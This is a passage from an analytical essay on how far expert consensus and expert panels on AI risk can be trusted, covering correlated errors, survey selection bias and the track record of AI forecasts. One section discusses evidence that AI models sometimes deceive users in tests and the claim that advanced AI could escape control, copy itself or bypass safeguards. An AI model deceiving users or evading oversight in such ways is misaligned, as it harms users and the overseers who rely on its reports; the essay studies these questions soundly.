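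*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) supports an extremely cautious approach for someone who has a panel's answers but doesn't know r. It proves that, for a choice between two actions when the world can be in one of two states, a strategy with the best guaranteed result can rely on one source and ignore all the others. This protects against the worst possible correlation, which is rarely the likely one. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) uses a weaker standard, under which a crowd is wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than that of a member picked at random. By that standard, a simple average never does worse than picking a member with equal chances, however much the members copy each other. A policymaker who suspects shared errors still has good reason to prefer the panel's average to one expert's guess,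 but much less reason to be confident in that average.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

Without a measured r, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as why the experts agree. Miller argues that if the consensus is knowledge-based, outsiders may infer from it that the claim is true. They would be reasoning like someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen, finds chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard, and infers that there is a mouse because a mouse best explains all three.

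Miller wants to rule out several other explanations for expert agreement. The experts may have hit on the truth by luck, like someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. They may all be misled, for example by a common prejudice or by evidence that points the wrong way. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as protecting their profession's standing, as Miller thinks geneticists did in a 1956 report on radiation. He proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree, that together make these explanations less likely.

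Agreement is evidence that a claim is true only if the experts mean the same thing by their words and accept the same kinds of evidence. Miller's counterexample is the document from a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which used key terms, such as "reproductive rights", that different parties could interpret in their own ways. He doesn't require agreement on everything. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means but use the same equations, so their consensus covers only what the equations predict.

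Expert agreement is stronger evidence for a claim when different kinds of evidence support it. If the same pattern appears under several types of microscope, it probably isn't an artefact of one of them. Scientists have no single accepted method for weighing different kinds of evidence against each other, so Miller requires only that the evidence appear to agree and that nobody ignore or suppress contrary results.

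**Social diversity.** Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by population and chemical studies that seem to fit together. Then it turns out that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence on paper hasn't changed, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. When the people who agree have different funders, backgrounds and interests, shared bias is a less plausible explanation. Their diversity also guards against biases that nobody has thought of yet.

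The second and third conditions are rough proxies for a low r, since people with different methods and funders are less likely to make the same mistake. The first condition ensures that the experts are answering the same question, but the shared methods it involves are one cause of correlated errors. Meeting it can therefore make a field's agreement easier to interpret while also making its experts more likely to share a mistake.

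### Rival accounts of a trustworthy consensus

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker requires complete agreement. He argues that knowledge best explains such agreement when the group is large, nobody has coerced its members, and they share no interest, ideology or bias that could account for it. Different biases, he argues, would lead people to different conclusions.

Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, denies this. She argues from historical cases that unrelated pressures often push people towards the same conclusion. Miller illustrates the point with stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, although a few researchers correctly proposed a bacterial cause. Miller finds several independent causes for the mistake. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought that the stomach was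 too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from lifelong antacids than they would from one course of antibiotics.

Tucker could still say that so many biases are very unlikely to all favor the same claim. But Miller's looser definition of consensus makes accidental consensus much more likely. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, for whatever reason, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is nearly 99%.

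Solomon thinks a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical successes in its field, such as correct predictions and working technology, and she considers that rare. Otherwise, she thinks scientists should stay divided among the competing theories in proportion to each theory's successes. Her standard makes sense for allocating research effort, but it helps less when a government has to act before any theory meets it.

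In defending the consensus on climate change, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes asks whether the theory itself rests on many observations, predicts successfully, has survived attempts to refute it, draws on different kinds of evidence that agree, and explains what it should. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, objects that the consensus then adds no reason to believe the theory, since the theory would have the same merits if only a minority of scientists accepted it. His logic is right, but her list is a good way to check whether a consensus deserves its reputation, provided that the person checking understands the science.

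Peter Vickers, another philosopher of science, is more willing to rely on the number of experts who agree. He thinks outsiders can treat a claim as settled once at least 95% of a large, international and varied scientific community would call it an established fact. The main advantage of this test over Oreskes's is that outsiders can apply it without reading the studies. The high threshold also excludes most claims that experts consider only likely.

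### The Bendectin trials

The main test case in Miller's *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts* is Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug made by Merrell. In the 1980s and early 1990s, plaintiffs across the United States sued, claiming that the drug had caused birth defects. Lower courts at first tended to rule for them. From the mid-1980s, a scientific consensus formed that Bendectin didn't cause birth defects, and courts cited it when they ruled for Merrell. Miller argues that these courts were wrong to treat the agreement itself as evidence.

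Most of the studies of pregnant women and their babies from 1981 to 1994 found no effect, and a few were inconclusive. But of nine animal studies carried out between 1981 and 1988, four found harm, three found none and two were inconclusive. In 1985 a group of toxicologists wrote to the journal *Teratology* saying they doubted whether anyone had established the drug's safety. Animal research on the drug then practically stopped. Courts increasingly refused to rely on animal studies or even admit them, so there was little demand for more.

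Miller argues that this consensus fails two of his conditions. One line of evidence had displaced another that was still unsettled, and the agreement was effectively among epidemiologists, while toxicologists remained divided. The scholars Gary Edmond and David Mercer argue that the courts also helped produce the consensus. If animal research stopped because judges ignored it, contrary findings would have stopped appearing whether or not the drug was harmful, so their absence is weak evidence of safety.

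There is a good case against Miller's condition. The legal scholar Joseph Sanders, whose history of the litigation Miller uses, thinks the animal studies were broadly consistent with the human ones. Animal tests often use very high doses, at which almost any substance does damage, so even a harmless drug would be expected to produce some alarming results. Human studies are also more direct evidence of a drug's effects on people. On this view, the human studies should have outweighed the animal studies, and Miller's condition lets weaker evidence block a conclusion that stronger evidence supports.

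In Miller's view, the courts could have relied on the human studies, but not on the fact that scientists agreed. He doesn't claim that the drug was harmful, that the courts ruled wrongly or that the studies were insufficient. He also thinks judges are qualified to decide whether a consensus rests on knowledge, because that is a judgment about a community and judges assess social facts all the time. This is the weakest part of his argument. A judge turns to the consensus because he or she doesn't know toxicology, but would need to know some to decide whether four positive animal studies were a real warning or a product of high doses.

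### A measured claim and a speculative one

People often claim both that current AI models sometimes deceive in tests and that advanced AI will probably escape human control. The same conditions separate these two claims, even if 90% of a panel accepted both.

Experts can agree on what would show that models sometimes deceive users in tests. They can give a model a task in which lying would help, and compare what it tells the user with what it did. They may disagree about whether a model can intend to deceive anyone, but they can still reach a consensus about the behaviour, just as physicists agree on what quantum mechanics predicts while disagreeing about how to interpret it. Because the claim is only that models sometimes deceive users, a few well-documented cases are enough to support it.

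The evidence can come from different methods and from people with different interests. Testers can read a model's transcripts and the reasoning it writes before answering, look for signs of lying in its internal activity, and change the incentives to see whether the lying stops. Other teams can repeat the test on other companies' models. A developer has commercial reasons to hope that its own model is honest, while an outside tester gains attention by showing that it isn't. If both report the same behaviour, and researchers who think the talk of catastrophe is overblown accept it too, it's hard to explain their agreement unless the behaviour is real.

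The consensus could still be unsound. If every team borrowed the same few contrived scenarios, their results would share any flaw in the design, and a model might be responding to the scenarios as fiction. But researchers can test for this by writing new scenarios. They can also establish the right answer in individual cases, then measure how often experts misjudge a transcript and how often they do so together, so they can estimate r for this kind of claim.

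The claim that advanced AI will probably escape human control is too vague to meet the first condition. "Advanced" could mean next year's models or machines that outperform people at everything. "Escape" could mean that a system copies itself to another computer for an afternoon, or that humans permanently lose the ability to correct it. The claim gives no date, so waiting could never prove it wrong. "Probably" makes it even harder to test, because a 60% chance of something is consistent with either outcome. Ninety experts could all endorse the claim while having several different futures in mind.

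There is also no record of superhuman systems from which to estimate how often people lose control of them. Experts instead have arguments about why a system with almost any goal might resist being switched off, extrapolations from tests on present models, and analogies with other species or large organisations. These are different kinds of argument, but they can all fail for the same reason, for instance if future systems do not pursue goals in the way the arguments assume. Dietrich and List's result implies that if experts all rely on one body of argument, a bigger panel can at best become as reliable as that body of argument, and nobody knows how reliable it is.

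Diversity among the experts is also harder to achieve. People with no special interest in AI can check a transcript, but people who already worry about losing control of AI have more reason to spend years studying that risk, so the pool of specialists may lean one way before anyone surveys it. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of their agreement as evidence depends partly on how many of them would hold the same view today if AI were in fact going to stay under control. Many might, because they would have read the same arguments and seen the same tests. If so, the likelihood ratio is much closer to 1 than it is for the claim about deception.

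The claim about losing control could still be true. By Miller's reasoning, the experts' reasons might justify belief even if their agreement adds little. Researchers can also test parts of the claim separately, such as whether a model can copy itself without permission or bypass a safeguard that its developers trusted. A consensus on those parts could meet all three conditions. The step from those parts to "will probably escape" would still depend on argument, so for that step a policymaker would learn more from the panel's written reasons than from its percentage.

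## Who joins AI safety and governance panels

An expert panel's final results include answers only from people who work in the field, come to the organisers' attention, agree to take part and stay until the last round. If people who worry about AI are more likely to get through these steps than people who don't, the panel will be more worried than the field, even if everyone on it answers honestly.

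Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for a survey and 300 of them are highly concerned about AI risk. If 40% of the concerned people reply and only 10% of the others do, the organisers receive 120 answers from concerned people and 70 from everyone else. Concerned people make up 30% of those eligible but 63% of the sample. Inviting 10,000 people would make the sample ten times as large, but concerned people would still make up 63% of it. The 19% response rate wouldn't reveal the imbalance, because it doesn't show how the people who replied differ from those who didn't.

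Differences that would look small if studied separately can compound over several stages of selection. Suppose one in ten computer science students is highly concerned about AI risk, and highly concerned people are 1.5 times as likely as others to enter the field, to be invited onto a panel, to reply, and to finish. The odds of being highly concerned are 1 to 9 among students and rise by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five, so 36% of the panel is highly concerned.

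These filters can also bias a panel in opposite directions. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense might ignore a survey about it, but so might a safety researcher who gets too many surveys. Organisers therefore can't correct the bias by assuming that every panel is too worried and lowering its estimates.

### Who enters the field and who gets an invitation

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses an imaginary student to describe a typical route into the field. She studies computer science in the United States and is interested in the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity, and decides to work on reducing risks from AI. Then she takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare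 time. In this story, her concern about AI comes before most of her technical study.

Entry into the wider field of AI research is also uneven. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the research community as mostly White and Asian, English-speaking and male, and concentrated in a few countries. It cites arguments that such a community tends to neglect the problems AI causes in India and other non-Western places. Even a panel that perfectly represented the world's AI researchers would still tend to neglect these problems.

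Organisers also have to decide what the field covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under that definition, someone who studies biased hiring software is a safety expert. The paper argues that the definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. An organiser who follows their narrower usage may not think to invite the person who studies hiring software.

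Personal networks probably make this worse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort papers and authors into "safety" and "ethics" and found that 83% of co-author ties stayed within one side. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The separation is less complete than this suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that matched both sets of keywords. Many organisers use snowball sampling, in which they ask participants to recommend colleagues. If people recommend the sort of colleagues they write papers with, an organiser who starts with safety researchers will mostly find more safety researchers.

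### How the Delphi study found its 272 experts

To recruit panelists, Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form, and contacted people through professional networks. The emails and nominations produced 163 participants from 826 invitations, a response rate of about 20%. The other 109 panelists, 40% of the total, came through the public form or the professional networks. The researchers could not track a response rate for this group, because nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

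Every expert needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. This requirement excludes people with no background, but it doesn't affect which qualified people volunteer. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who nominate themselves "may be systematically more concerned about AI risks than the broader expert population". They add that experts rated only risks within their own specialities, where their concern may be greatest.

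The warning does not include an estimate of the effect's size, which could be large. If the 163 invited experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 15% on average and the 109 self-nominated experts put it at 30%, the panel's mean would be 21%, close to the published figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The mean would also be 21% if both groups gave that estimate, but self-nomination would then have little effect. Publishing the two groups' estimates separately would help distinguish these cases.

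The panel was also narrow for an international one. The study reports that 79% of its experts were from Europe or North America, which is 167 of the 211 who gave a region. The other 61 gave none. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Only nine of the 227 people who named a type of employer worked for a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models. The panel therefore gave developers of general-purpose AI much of the responsibility for dealing with the risks with little input from people who work for the leading ones.

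### What changes when the mix of experts changes

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports its survey results by profession, which gives some idea of how much the choice of experts matters. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. Field also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

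| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If a panel had equal numbers of safety researchers and academics, its average response on whether the risks are overstated would be 2.42, which looks like disagreement. With one safety researcher for every nine academics, the average would be 3.10, slightly on the side of agreement. An organiser could get either result by changing the mix of panellists, even if nobody changed their mind. The mix matters much less for the last statement, which all three groups reject.

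The averages for safety researchers are unreliable, though. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten of 111 people, and most of them came from the one fellowship. Field's nine averages for the group are all exact sevenths (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example), so they probably come from only seven people. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average on overstated risks would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is wide enough that it probably exists, but its size is too uncertain to quote.

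Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and hopes that splitting the sample by profession reduces the problem. Splitting the sample stops a surplus of safety researchers from distorting the academics' average, but it can't correct that average if the academics who replied are more interested in safety than those who didn't. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last third of the survey.

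### The 2023 governance survey

The survey by Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had a much better response rate, with 51 replies from 92 invitations, but its invitation list was a weakness. The researchers say the list was probably biased towards people they knew, and that it leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They suggest that future surveys add safety engineers, junior researchers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

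Seven of the 50 practices each had the agreement of 98% of respondents. These were outside audits, risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), restrictions on how people can use a model, monitoring of its use, and internal review before publishing research. Only 4.5% of the survey's 2,285 ratings indicated any disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to the high agreement, since people who agree that companies should test for dangerous capabilities may disagree about what to do when a test finds one.

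The list of practices may have contributed too. The researchers took some of them from what AI companies already did or had announced, and 25 of the respondents worked at such companies, compared with 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff averaged 1.54, civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16. Schuett and colleagues conclude that people closer to the technology support the practices more, but company staff may partly have been endorsing their employers' existing policies. The statistical test of the difference counted every rating as a separate observation, although one person could give 50 of them, so it overstates the strength of evidence from a few dozen people.

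Company staff gave less support to some measures that would have restricted their employers. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 for the others, and 0.5 on notifying governments before a release, compared with 1.5 for academics. With so few people, neither difference was statistically significant.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. In spring 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red teaming, and OpenAI had brought in an outside group to test GPT-4 before release. Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that AGI companies had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. That July, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the European Union followed with a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Companies also began to publish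 frameworks for managing severe risks. *Whose Safety?* (2026) points out that they designed these frameworks internally, not through public deliberation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and Saeri and colleagues cite *Time*'s report on the change when they warn that self-regulation may fail. The 2023 respondents gave their own views of what companies should do, and their near-unanimity was a poor predictor of how long a company would keep a burdensome commitment.

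### Who is the right expert?

Critics object that these surveys keep consulting the same community. Ahmed and colleagues call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace how it sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Grants from the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, also helped many of its organisations and projects in 2022. The community carried on after his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

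*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws two worries from this work: a close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation may stop noticing its shared mistakes, and a fairly small number of people have a lot of influence on policy. Some insiders would accept at least part of the second point. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a staff member of the funder Open Philanthropy credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, arguably including company safety policies and the draft European code, to dozens of people working for years mostly out of sight. The staff member adds that many of them had read about AI risk years earlier.

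Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Whose Safety?* is much harsher, endorsing an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's ideas descend from a second wave of eugenics. Even if that history is right, it wouldn't show that a particular claim about AI is false. Shared funders and assumptions matter more directly here, because they make panelists' errors less independent.

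In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) defends safety specialists. He argues that most AI researchers are experts in a subfield such as computer vision, which doesn't make them experts in safety, just as knowing everything about cement doesn't tell someone where a building's emergency exits should go. He also thinks developers have an obvious conflict of interest, since their careers and shares depend on AI development continuing freely. He answers the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that it misrepresents their views and that majority opinion doesn't determine the facts anyway.

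Yampolskiy's point about cement is a good one, because training a model to recognise images teaches a person little about whether a future system would resist correction. Field's results seem to support him, since 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. But recognising it mainly shows that someone has read the literature that uses it. Familiarity with the idea was also only weakly correlated with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

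His other arguments also apply to his own side. Safety researchers have careers and grants that depend on the risk being serious, so conflicts of interest don't favour either side as clearly as he suggests. And if majorities don't settle facts, as he says, then the open letters with thousands of signatures that he presents as proof of a broad consensus give his case little support.

Who should sit on a panel depends on its purpose. To learn what AI researchers think, organisers need a cross-section of them, including those who have never read a safety paper. If the aim is to find out whether a claim is true, the panel should be made up of the people who know most about it. Specialists are the right choice for that only if years of studying the risk have taught them something about it, and the two sides disagree about whether they have.

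### Does study lead to concern, or concern to study?

Suppose 30% of AI researchers are highly concerned about AI risk, compared with 63% of safety specialists. The difference could come entirely from who enters the field, if concerned researchers are four times as likely to specialise in safety and nobody changes their mind. It could also come entirely from working in the field, if both groups are equally likely to specialise but about 47% of those who arrive unconcerned become concerned through their work. A single survey of specialists could not distinguish these explanations, because it would find 63% in both cases.

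Following people over time would help to show whether concern about AI risk leads people to study safety or studying safety makes them more concerned. Researchers could survey a large group of PhD students about AI risk before they choose a speciality, and again several years later. If concern leads to study, the future safety specialists will already be more worried than their classmates in the first survey. If study leads to concern, they will start out much like their classmates and become more worried afterwards. The second survey would have to include people who had left safety research, because if the unconvinced tend to quit, the specialists who remain will be more worried on average even if none of them has changed their view.

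An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. A safety fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, and researchers could compare those who got places with those who didn't a year later. The result would hold only for people interested enough to apply. An AI company could include more sceptics in an experiment by assigning randomly chosen engineers to a few months of safety work.

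Field ran a very small version of this experiment. Respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to show that the passages had any effect. This is some evidence against the idea that people are quickly persuaded. But the reading took less than five minutes, so it hardly tests Yampolskiy's claim that a sharp mind can't easily study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

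Even if long study did make people more worried, the worry could still be mistaken, because months of reading mostly one side's arguments might persuade people whether or not that side is right. A better experiment would give some participants the strongest sceptical work to study for just as long. If they became less worried by about as much as the others became more worried, the choice of reading would explain the changes. If both groups ended up more worried, that would be a better reason to defer to people who have studied the subject. The case for deferring would be stronger still if the people who studied longest also made better predictions about things that can be checked.

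### What organisers can do about it

The simplest improvement is to start from a sampling frame, a list of everyone eligible, and invite people from it at random. The 20,690 authors whom Roytburg and Miller identified would make a reasonable frame for technical research on AI safety and ethics. It would miss civil servants, lawyers and company staff who don't publish at conferences, so a governance panel would need other lists too. Some people still won't reply, but readers will be able to see who had the chance to.

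Organisers can then check whether the people who didn't reply differ from those who did. They might phone 50 non-respondents chosen at random and ask them one question from the survey, or compare people who answered only after several reminders with those who answered at once. Without such a check, a low response rate leaves a wide range of possible results. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, or about 48 people if all 111 respondents answered that question. If the 979 people who didn't reply all disagreed, the share among everyone invited would be 4%, and if they all agreed it would be 94%. The true figure is surely far from both extremes, but the replies alone can't show where it is.

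Reweighting can correct a lopsided sample when organisers know the makeup of the whole field. In the example of 1,000 eligible people, suppose 90% of the concerned respondents want mandatory audits and 40% of the others do. The raw result is 136 out of 190, or 72%. Counting each concerned respondent as 2.5 people and each of the others as 10 restores the real proportions, and support falls to 55%. Because some answers now count four times as much as others, the 190 replies give only about as much precision as 129 equally weighted ones.

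Nobody knows how many people in the field are highly concerned, so organisers can weight responses only by things they can count, such as employer, region or discipline. This works only if the people who replied resemble those in the same category who didn't. Weighting also can't add views that the survey never collected. Saeri and colleagues suggest re-weighted sampling for future studies, but re-weighting could not make the two African experts on their panel representative of Africa.

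Reporting results by subgroup requires no assumptions about the people who didn't reply. Six of the 76 people (7.9%) on the panel assembled by Uuk and colleagues came from industry, whereas about half of the respondents to the 2023 survey worked at AI companies. Comparing support for audits among company staff in the two surveys would be fairer than comparing the totals. Each subgroup's size has to appear next to its result, because one person changing sides in a group of six moves the figure by 17 percentage points.

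## How accurate AI experts' shared forecasts have been

Most of what experts agree on about AI governance will never be tested against events. No event can show that companies should pay for outside audits, since that depends partly on how much cost people will accept for more safety. A claim about what a policy would achieve can be tested only if somebody adopts the policy. The 2025 Delphi panel estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 both with and without new efforts to reduce the risks. At most one of those scenarios will happen, so at least half of the estimates will never be scored. Saeri and colleagues warn that the panel's averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

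### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a group gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events and about 70 of them happen, the group is well calibrated at that level. A single event is weak evidence of calibration, because events with a 30% chance still happen about three times in ten. Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning the outcome is known under rules the organisers wrote in advance.

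A well-calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01, 50% scores 0.25 and 10% scores 0.81.

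Groups can forecast everyday questions well. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Katja Grace and colleagues have run large surveys asking published machine-learning researchers when AI will reach various milestones. If the researchers' combined forecast gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2035 and it arrives in 2026, that alone doesn't prove them wrong. If they are well calibrated, about half of a long list of milestones should arrive before their 50% dates. If nearly all arrive early, the researchers probably underestimated the pace of progress, though the evidence is weaker when milestones share a cause,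 since one advance in training can bring forward a dozen at once.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to test experts' forecasts about AI risk began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how they forecast in four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved others' forecasts. The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century.

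By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. AI had progressed much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

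| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

With each row scored as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Someone who answered 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. The errors on the four rows aren't independent, though, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have gotten all four wrong.

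Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million. In both fields the experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect knowledge of AI, or just a tendency among specialists to be optimistic about technology, which happened to be right for AI.

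Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth, but even the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

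The Institute also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100, since a better record might have been a reason to trust one side's estimates. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim a better record on this evidence. However, only 38 questions had been resolved, many of them about bioweapons, nuclear weapons or energy, so the comparison could have missed a modest relationship.

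### What the newer panel expected of mathematics and coding

The *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), which includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, makes forecasts often enough to compare them with recent progress. In August and September 2025, its members estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

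In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, produced with AI. The answer for 2027, to which the experts gave a 10% chance of yes, will almost certainly still be no, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, so a proof from November 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. Recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven solved before AI had a part in it.

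Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP research, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that those rules led him to put the chance by 2027 at just 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said the company might be close to a solution. If the Clay Institute recognises the proof by 2030 and the AI contribution qualifies, Mayland's Brier score for that date will be 0.36 and the median expert's about 0.63.

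The 2027 scores will therefore show almost nothing about which panelists understood AI's mathematical ability. Some gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule. Others thought that AI couldn't do such creative mathematics or would need an entirely new design first. The second group's reasoning has held up much less well, but both groups will get good scores. A policymaker who wants to learn from the result should read the panelists' explanations as well as the numbers.

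Coding gives a cleaner comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. When LEAP opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that more than four-fifths of the progress experts had expected over eight months appeared within three weeks.

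In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Benjamin Todd (2026) finds a similar pattern across 18 months of forecasts. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. But a different choice of forecasts can give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Ordinary forecasters also sometimes expect too much, as they did on one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

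### Forecasts of catastrophe and how to read them

LEAP's May and June 2026 survey asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These figures are far below the Delphi panel's estimates of 10% and higher, but the two studies defined catastrophe differently. LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi study's was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's figures are also medians, whereas the Delphi panel's are means.

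For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert put the probability by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports that both groups gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count toward that forecast because the models had already been released, but it is still highly relevant to whether governments will intervene.

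Several of the panel's questions cannot be checked against an outside event. On artificial general intelligence, LEAP asked for the chance that most of its own panelists would agree, before 2100, that it exists. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the middle estimate of the date if that happens. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the result. Because the question is about the panel's future judgment, experts could forecast the answer perfectly even if the panel were mistaken about whether machines had reached human ability.

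The Forecasting Research Institute has made this mistake itself. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, it first presented a forecast of panelists' later opinions as if it were the probability of the event. It corrected the report after readers objected.

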